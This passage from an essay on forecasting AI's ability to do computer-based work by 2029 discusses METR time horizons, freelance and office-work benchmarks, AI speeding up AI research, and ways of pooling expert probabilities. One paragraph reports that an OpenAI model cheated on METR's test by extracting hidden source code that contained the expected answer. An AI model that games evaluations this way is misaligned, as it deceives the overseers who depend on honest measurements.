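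OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was on pace compared with the group's forecasting model, but at two thirds of the pace shown in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. Overall, the group estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

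Forecasters who grade their own work can be generous, but the group chose the less flattering average. Averaging the 15 numerical predictions individually would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. Its verdicts on the descriptive predictions leave more room for leniency. For example, it rated the prediction that AI systems in 2025 would function more like employees "fairly accurate", and another judge might disagree. Todd gives a more recent pace of 70% to 90%, but he takes it from the AI Futures Project's own update, so it isn't an independent check.

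The exact percentage matters a lot for a claim about 2029. The scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 51 months, until mid-2029, while at 90% it would take 37 months, until spring 2028. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for that, it estimated that AI would progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

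All of this assumes that the later part of the scenario will prove as accurate as the first. The predictions graded so far mostly extend existing trends. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI will take over AI research and speed it up enormously, and the predicted date for that hasn't arrived yet.

### Older predictions

In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had helped build some of the first AI programs and knew the technology as well as anyone, but his forecast was off by at least four decades.

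*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years from when they were made, regardless of the year. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason not to accept a date merely because an expert gave it. These results apply less directly to forecasts like those of Klein's callers, who expected AGI in two or three years and could consult measured trends that Simon never had.

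Researchers have been better at predicting specific achievements. The 352 who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016 estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their estimates with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall.

### Whether accuracy about tests carries over to 2029

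In 2025, accuracy about test scores didn't show whose HLMI dates deserved more trust, so the fact that optimists were closer on those scores doesn't mean they are probably right about 2029 too. Epoch AI could check this in part because the AI Digest had also asked its respondents when they expected HLMI. On the five AI tests, those who expected it by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

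That isn't very surprising, because people can agree about tests and still disagree about what the scores mean. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, which even a perfect score on FrontierMath wouldn't settle.

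A result supports one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose a reader thinks the early and late views of when AGI will arrive are equally likely to be right. If a 94% score on FrontierMath by September 2026 was 50% likely under the early view and 25% likely under the late one, that score should raise the reader's confidence in the early view from 50% to 67%. If it was equally likely under both, the reader should stay at 50%. The early group in the AI Digest survey gave higher forecasts for tests, so the rapid progress of 2026 probably favours the early view somewhat.

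Such a correction could bring forward the AGI forecast of the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel by about one year or about ten. They expected AI to handle day-long software tasks by 2028 and, if AGI comes this century, to reach it in 2047. If their forecast for software tasks alone allowed twice as long as it will take, AGI would come around 2046. If they also allowed twice as long for the 19 years in between, it would come around 2036 or 2037. Both dates are well after 2029, though the Institute's definition of AGI is stricter than the reference event.

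In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Accuracy on one kind of question may not extend to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same problem about AI systems that forecast. They now match top human forecasters on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how well they do on less familiar ones.

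Revenue is better evidence than test scores because customers pay only for what they find useful. Even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey underestimated it by almost half, but companies can be too optimistic about it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report from October 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Revenue also doesn't show whether a firm is replacing its clerks or giving each of them a better tool.

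The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has answered at least one question that was more directly about work. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was too low again, but in those tasks AI assisted a worker rather than doing the job itself.

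## Comparing the forecast with AI performance at computer-based work

To take over a job rather than assist the person who does it, an AI system has to finish long pieces of work without help. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete this way. Other organisations have tested AI on tasks taken from real jobs, and their results vary widely.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

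METR has a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a task's length is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeed at it. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

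p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and b shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

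METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the data hardly show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729.

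Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, and from 3.1 hours it takes 5.8. The date depends on how long each doubling takes. METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so four and seven months are reasonable values to try.

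We can do the same calculation for higher success rates if we assume METR's curve keeps its shape. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply that b is about 0.84, which gives a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | One month, doubling every four months | One month, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
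| 80% | 3.1 hours | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 95% | About 30 minutes | Start of 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

The last two rows are much less certain than the first two. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result, though it expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend. Because 16 hours is a minimum, the real curve may be flatter, which would make the 95% and 99% horizons even shorter.

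The 99% row also sets a higher bar than the reference event, since competent professionals don't complete 99% of their month-long projects successfully. The 80% and 95% rows are a fairer comparison. Both dates fall before the deadline of 31 December 2029 at the faster pace, but only the 80% date does at the slower pace.

Recent progress fits a doubling time of four months better than one of seven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from 16 hours in March, that length would have reached 40 hours by late August if it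 doubled every four months, just before OpenAI released Astra, and by late December if it doubled every seven. The comparison is rough because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime.

### Why a horizon on software tasks is not a share of jobs

Even if the 80% horizon reaches a month in early 2028, that would not mean AI could do 80% of office jobs, or even 80% of a programmer's job. METR's tasks are mostly about software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and they suit someone with little background knowledge, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Most jobs require dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

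METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, including driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in METR's main results but grew about as fast, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). If that gap still held in March 2026, a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes of clicking through forms and spreadsheets. If horizons then doubled every four months, the 50% horizon for such work would reach a month between early and mid-2029, and the 80% horizon would do so between late 2029 and spring 2030. The gap may have narrowed since METR measured it, because developers have worked hard on computer use.

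Internal data from AI companies show how agents perform on tasks not designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

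In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data contradict METR's chart. He puts the 80% horizon for real research work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. By his calculation, METR's trend implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long. But he uses a projection for the newest models, and Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3.1 hours was about 12 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam also notes that someone who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the programmers METR hires, so familiarity alone could explain much of the gap.

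His stronger point is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown slowly. To check this, we can treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and fit METR's kind of curve to each month's results. On this estimate, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. If both rates continued, the 50% horizon would reach a month in spring 2029 and the 80% horizon around 2041.

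The 2041 date is too weakly supported to treat as a forecast. It comes from extending a line through two months of data to task lengths that OpenAI's figures don't cover. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the calculation shows how Naam and METR can both be right about the data. Agents can quickly become capable of longer tasks while their reliability on short ones improves slowly. An employer who wants to replace a clerk needs an agent that can do long tasks and is reliable on short ones.

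### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI output with work by industry experts on 1,320 realistic tasks from many occupations, which take an expert about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by early February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. OpenAI has since built a harder internal version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this version, but without the score itself, the gain doesn't show how close the model is to a professional.

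AI scores much lower on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out. Eight months later, in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1% (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*).

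A writer could therefore truthfully report either that AI has matched professionals on realistic work or that it fails at five out of six freelance projects. The results differ partly because the freelance projects are long, averaging more than 25 hours. They also often require drawings, video or sound, which are irrelevant to a payroll clerk's job but essential to an animator's, and the reference event covers both jobs.

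Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen very fast from a low start. The ratio of successes to failures grew about 7.5 times in eight months. At that pace, the score would pass 95% at the beginning of 2028, or in August 2029 at half that pace. But most of the rise came from one new model, Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% in the same results, so the trend depends heavily on whether Fable 5 is typical of the models that follow.

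Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can do all computer-based work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find out what the client wants, and a good score on a finished brief is little evidence that AI can do that.

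OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate a computer. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Nearly halving the time matters to an employer, but with a success rate below three in four, somebody still has to check the work.

OpenAI has also published a more direct measure of consistency. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62), and a bookkeeper who made mistakes that often would need close supervision.

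### The MIT projection for 2029

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied a much wider range of occupations. The March 2026 version of their study covered more than 3,000 text-based tasks. Experienced workers scored AI answers from 1 to 9 in more than 17,000 evaluations. A score of 7 meant that a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits, 8 meant average quality and 9 superior. If recent progress continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to reach average success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, counting a score of at least 7 as success.

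Their results are close to METR's on the speed of progress but differ on its effect. The length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer, from 60% to about 52% for a task ten times as long. This slow decline helps AI with long tasks, but it also means that each doubling in task length barely improves its reliability on short ones.

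In the third quarter of 2025, AI succeeded at about 65% of tasks lasting three to four hours. If the length of tasks it can complete at that rate doubled every 3.8 months, it would double about 13 times by the end of 2029, and AI would then succeed at about 65% of tasks roughly 10,000 times as long. However, its success rate on three- to four-hour tasks would rise only to about 87%.

Projections from failure rates are similar. Mertens and colleagues estimate that failure rates halve every 2.4 to 3.2 years. Reducing a failure rate from 35% to 1% takes about five halvings, or 12 to 16 years. Counting from 2025, AI would reach 99% reliability between about 2037 and 2042. It would get there much sooner if METR's steeper curve describes office work better.

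The projection of 80% to 95% is weaker than the reference event for several reasons. The first is its low standard of quality. For a task that takes an hour, the curves fitted to pooled data from all the models in the study give success rates of about 63% at the minimal standard, 52% at average quality and 27% at superior quality. If the odds ratio between the minimal and average standards stayed the same, 80% to 95% at the minimal standard would mean about 72% to 92% at average quality.

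The selection of tasks also favours AI. The researchers used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time, so the results exclude the parts of a job where such models are little or no help. The average success rate also hides weak areas such as legal tasks, where the rate was 47%, compared with 73% for text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The reference event requires AI to match humans in nearly all jobs done wholly at a computer, including paralegal work.

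Finally, the AI received all the information it needed for each task, which workers often have to find. Mertens warned in Murray's *How will AI automation hit* that a success rate does not mean that firms could automate the same share of tasks today. The projection is an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. The projection is good evidence that AI will be widely useful by 2029, but only modest evidence that it will be able to do whole jobs.

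### Trying to automate a job at Epoch AI

Tests like these leave out obstacles that appear only when someone tries to hand real work to AI. In February 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tried this with three tasks and forecast when AI would do each well enough to be useful.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
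| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that rewriting was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The agents did worst at the last task, which is mostly tedious copying and takes the writer about two hours. One agent hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers. A single such mistake could cost more than the labour saved, so an employer may need much higher reliability for irreversible actions than for drafts that someone will check.

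The article failed partly because the model lacked context, such as the writer's preferences. About 40 comments fixed some problems, but new ones appeared. A human colleague would remember the comments next time. *Continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, would help models do the same, and Epoch AI expects them to get better at it. If they don't, even a capable model will start each new assignment without what it learned on earlier ones.

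The writer expects AI to do large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029, and to take it over entirely a handful of years later. The latest of the three dates is early 2029, but the writer expects other parts of the job to become the bottleneck once AI can do these tasks. For podcasts, AI might write better questions than the staff, but someone would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. The writer's forecast supports Buchanan's wording, "key parts" of demanding jobs, more than Klein's original description.

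One person's experiment with three tasks can't settle the matter. The writer deliberately chose difficult tasks, and the models were much weaker than today's. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tried six newer models on real tasks at Epoch AI. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

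METR's newest tests also found weaknesses in judgment. Models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Rewarding checkable answers has improved coding and mathematics, but this is harder to do where success is vague or takes months to appear, as when a manager chooses which product to develop. Many office tasks involve less judgment, so the weakness matters more for some jobs than for others.

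### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect AI to overcome these obstacles quickly is that it increasingly helps to build better AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR examined data from inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to three times as fast), at least on easily measured tasks. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

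Outsiders can't fully check this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause.

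Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't yet stopped AI labour from helping, though it could later.

METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months already includes any help AI gave to researchers, so only a further acceleration would bring the dates in the earlier table forward. If the first doubling after March 2026 took four months and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before, the 80% horizon would reach a month in autumn 2027 instead of early 2028, and the 99% horizon would reach a month in summer 2028 instead of at the end of 2029. The same formula gives an infinite horizon by July 2029, so it must fail at some point.

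The AI Futures Project's model includes this kind of feedback. It first forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI able to take over all the programming in a leading AI project, by extrapolating METR's time horizon until it reaches a length the user considers sufficient. It then estimates how much the automated coder would speed up the rest of AI research. A METR researcher has published a simpler version that forecasts near-full automation of AI research, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

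The result depends heavily on the task length that the user chooses as the requirement. If the 80% horizon doubles steadily every four months from Mythos Preview's level, a requirement of one month gives early 2028, a working year gives spring 2029, and ten working years gives mid-2030. Nobody knows which requirement is right, because no AI has yet taken over all of a company's programming. An automated coder would also fall far short of the reference event, because it would do only one kind of computer work.

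### What AI can do and what people use it for

Even after the reference event, firms would have to reorganise work, connect AI to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Mertens and colleagues think adoption could take substantially longer than the improvement in capability.

Widespread use wouldn't prove that the event had happened. Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That figure includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, and it doesn't show how many firms let AI do a job from start to finish.

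Use within a single firm is better evidence about cost, which is part of the reference event. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices it charges customers. That would pay the salaries of five professionals who each earn $120,000 a year, or about $480 per working day. The agents may do more than five people's work, and they cost OpenAI less than its customers pay. Prices are also falling. IBTimes UK reports that on one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. If prices keep falling, cost will probably delay the reference event less than reliability does.

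## Combining the evidence and reporting it

The sources so far give a 5% to 75% chance that something like the reference event will happen by the end of 2029. To get one estimate, a reader has to convert each forecast to the same event and date, work out which sources repeat each other, and average the rest. Reasonable people will make these choices differently, so it is worth recording each one and checking how much the estimate depends on it.

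### Converting each forecast

Averaging the years people name, without first doing the conversion, can give a badly wrong answer. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study of foodborne illness in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the median of their averaged probability distributions was close to 200.

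Averaging dates for AGI can mislead in the same way. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029, another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2060, and each puts 5% on either side of their range. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives mid-2038 to mid-2045, which leaves almost no chance of AGI by the end of 2029. Averaging their probabilities gives nearly 50% by then. Cooke (2026) adds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that some best guesses miss by so much that consulting more experts can make the average guess worse. Averaging whole probability distributions doesn't have this problem.

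The first step is to find each source's probability for the end of 2029. If a source gives probabilities only for an earlier and a later date, the simplest way to estimate the 2029 figure is to draw a straight line between them. The 2023 AI Impacts survey didn't ask about 2029, so its 15% for HLMI is interpolated this way, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

An old forecast also needs correcting for the time that has passed without the event, as Samotsvety's did. If F(now) is the chance it gave the event of happening by today, the chance that remains for the period up to the end of 2029 is

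[F(2029) − F(now)] / [1 − F(now)].

Linear interpolation from the survey date gives about an 8% chance of HLMI arriving before late 2026. If it has not arrived by then, the 15% falls to (0.15 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 0.07/0.92, or about 8%.

No formula can convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of another. HLMI includes physical work, so the same researchers should give the reference event a higher chance, and respondents to the next survey expected HLMI five years sooner. Doubling the 8% to allow for both gives about 15% again, but someone else could defend 10% or 25%.

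For Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, we can work backwards from the price. If OpenAI would announce AGI with probability a when the reference event has happened and b when it hasn't, the price implies that the event has a probability of

(price − b) / (a − b).

With a = 80% and b = 25%, a price of 44 cents implies a probability of 35%. That rises to 49% if b is 10% and falls to 20% if b is 35%. The price is therefore of little use to someone who can't estimate how freely OpenAI will use the word.

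The last step before averaging is to group sources that share people, incentives or evidence and give each group a single weight. Otherwise the best-connected people get the most weight, even though twenty of their judgments may be equivalent to only two independent ones, by the earlier formula for the effective number of independent judgments.

### Two ways to average probabilities

The obvious rule is a weighted average. If the groups' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the result is

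P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The other common rule averages *log-odds*. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. We take the natural logarithm of each group's odds, average the logarithms and convert the result back:

L = w₁ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ ln[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)], and P = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Four made-up forecasts of 3%, 15%, 25% and 50%, weighted equally, have an average of 23%. Their log-odds are −3.48, −1.73, −1.10 and 0, which average −1.58, or 17% when converted back to a probability.

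Averaging probabilities is correct if exactly one of the forecasts is right and we have no idea which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule, starting with a similar case where a reader who knows nothing about the subject can't tell which of two experts to trust.

Averaging log-odds treats new evidence more consistently than averaging probabilities. Suppose all four forecasters see a new model and double their odds. The odds from the log-odds average also double, raising the probability from 17% to 29%. The ordinary average of the probabilities rises from 23% to 35%, but doubling the odds of 23% would have given 38%, so with this method the result depends on whether we average before or after the forecasters update.

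The log-odds rule is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, so it is sensitive to small probabilities. Lowering the 3% forecast to 0.3% would cut the log-odds average from 17% to 10%. This is a drawback here because small probabilities for 2029 are often interpolated from answers about 2039 or later. It is safest to calculate both averages and report the difference.

### A worked estimate

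The same exercise with real sources needs five inputs.

| Group | Figures for the end of 2029 | Input |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI Impacts survey, converted as above | 15% |
| Standing panel | Forecasting Research Institute, 5% for a mostly stricter event, doubled | 10% |
| Platforms and forecasting teams | Metaculus 42%, Kalshi 35%, Samotsvety 23% | 33% |
| Insiders | METR staff 55%, AI safety leaders 38%, Amodei 75% | 55% |
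| Performance trends | The reader's own judgment | 20% |

Every number in the table involves an interpolation or a guess, and some also reflect flaws in their sources, such as the requirement in Metaculus' question that the AI assemble a model Ferrari.

The figures for insiders are the weakest. The 55% for METR staff is a guess that falls within the poll's wide limits and allows for the earlier deadline. The table's figure for the AI safety leaders comes from moving their dates two years earlier to exclude physical work, then interpolating. Amodei's 75% is the middle of his "70 or 80 percent" for remote work by March 2029. Klein's callers gave no probabilities, so they can't contribute a number.

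The last input combines two probabilities estimated from measurements of AI performance. The first is the probability that the fast trends continue until the end of 2029. The second is the probability that, if they do, AI becomes reliable enough by then in nearly all computer jobs, including the messy ones. Multiplying estimates of 50% and 40% gives 20%, ignoring the small chance that the event happens even though the trends slow down. The other groups have seen the same charts, so this input is not fully independent of their forecasts.

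With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 27% and averaging the log-odds gives 24%. The weight given to insiders affects the result much more than the choice between these two rules. In this table, the other four groups share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight on insiders | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% |
| 20% (equal weights) | 27% | 24% |
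| 50% | 37% | 34% |

The result therefore ranges from about 18% to 37%. Changing any one input has less effect. Halving the panel's 10% lowers the equal-weight average by one point, and doubling the 20% for performance trends raises it by four. Replacing the 55% for insiders with the lowest or highest figure in that group still leaves the average between 23% and 31%.

The average also depends on how the figures are grouped. If all nine figures in the table counted equally, the average would be 35%, because insiders and forecasting platforms would supply six of the nine.

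A reader who accepts these inputs would have to give insiders about 86% of the weight to conclude that the event is more likely than not. Someone could also reach 50% by disputing the inputs, for example by arguing that the panel's and the researchers' answers are badly out of date.

### Whether better forecasters should count for more

Equal weights can seem inadequate when some experts have better records than others. Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative. Organisers first ask experts questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will. Experts give a range for each answer, and they earn more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should.

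Cooke and his co-authors tested this on 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49. They also produced much narrower combined ranges, though these were slightly less accurate statistically. The advantage was largest in studies where the best expert was very good.

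Other reviews are less favorable. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, report that researchers don't agree on a best method and that advanced weighting has improved only marginally on equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds that simple averages often beat sophisticated schemes. One reason is that analysts have to estimate the weights from past forecast errors, and mistakes in the weights can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

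*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) helps to reconcile these findings. It simulates Cooke's method with eight experts who answer 20 test questions. Weighting all eight by their scores reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Tuning the weights for the best result on the test questions put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing on new questions.

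For AGI, nobody has 20 suitable test questions, and accuracy in forecasting benchmarks hasn't shown whose HLMI dates deserve more trust. A modest adjustment is still defensible. Because company leaders' forecasts of recent progress were off by less than other groups', someone could raise the insiders' weight from 20% to 30%, which moves the average from 27% to 30%. Giving insiders nearly all the weight for that reason would repeat the mistake in the simulation.

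### Pushing the average towards the extremes

Some forecasters *extremize* a pooled probability, which means moving it further from the estimate everyone started with. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates the reason with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip in private, and both flips come up heads. Each expert should now give the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads, so their average is also two thirds. But someone who had seen both flips would say three quarters. The average is too close to the starting estimate of one half because each expert has only part of the evidence.

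If both experts had watched the same flip, the correct combined probability would be two thirds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends some kind of average when the experts' evidence overlaps heavily, and extremizing when it doesn't. In the mathematical model in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), extremizing slightly is more likely to improve a forecast than to harm it.

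For AGI by 2029, it isn't even clear whether to adjust the average forecast up or down. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by a factor such as 1.5, which moves a forecast away from 50%. That would cut the log-odds average from 24% to 15%. But the method treats 50% as the starting point, and few people would have started there. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) takes into account the base rate that everyone knows, such as a 10% chance of rain on any day in Phoenix, and points out that averaging two experts' forecasts pulls the result too far towards that base rate. If two experts with separate evidence both forecast a 30% chance of rain there, the combined forecast should be above 30%, whereas the usual method would put it below.

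After some 70 years of AI research without success, the crude rule applied earlier to Marcus's four problems gives AGI a base rate of about 4% for the next three years. Pushing the 24% away from 4% by the same factor of 1.5 raises it to 46%. The same correction can therefore give 15% or 46%, depending on the starting point, a bigger difference than any choice of weights produced. Since AI forecasters mostly study the same charts, it is better to leave the average unadjusted.

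### When a small chance is enough

A reader may not need to settle on a single probability. A precaution that costs C whether or not the event happens, and saves B if it does, is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds C/B.

For example, a college that trains bookkeepers might spend $50,000 drawing up a plan to retrain its students. If the plan would save $1 million in the event that AI took over bookkeeping by 2029, it is worth having when the chance of that is above 5%. Closing the course now might save the same amount but cost $400,000 in lost fees and staff, so it makes sense only when the chance is above 40%.

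All five groups in the worked estimate put the chance above 5%, so the college can draw up its plan whichever group it believes, but only the insiders put it above 40%, so whether to close the course depends on whom the college trusts. A small chance justifies cheap, reversible steps much more easily than drastic ones, and anyone who cites it to support a drastic step should also estimate the harm that step would do if AGI didn't come.

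*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted and RAND staff then checked and revised, points out that defence planners prepare a response to an attack without waiting for agreement on its odds. It recommends doing the same for AGI and deciding in advance which events would prompt a change of plan. Its examples include AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. The college could set its own trigger, such as a local accounting firm letting AI close a client's books without a human check, and keep the course open until that happens.

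### What a report of expert opinion should state

A journalist reporting expert forecasts should state who answered, how they were found, how many there were, and when they answered. The journalist should also state what event they were forecasting, what probability they gave it and by what date, how widely their answers varied, and what they stand to gain from being believed. If any of these facts is missing, the journalist should say so, because readers tend to assume the most impressive possibility.

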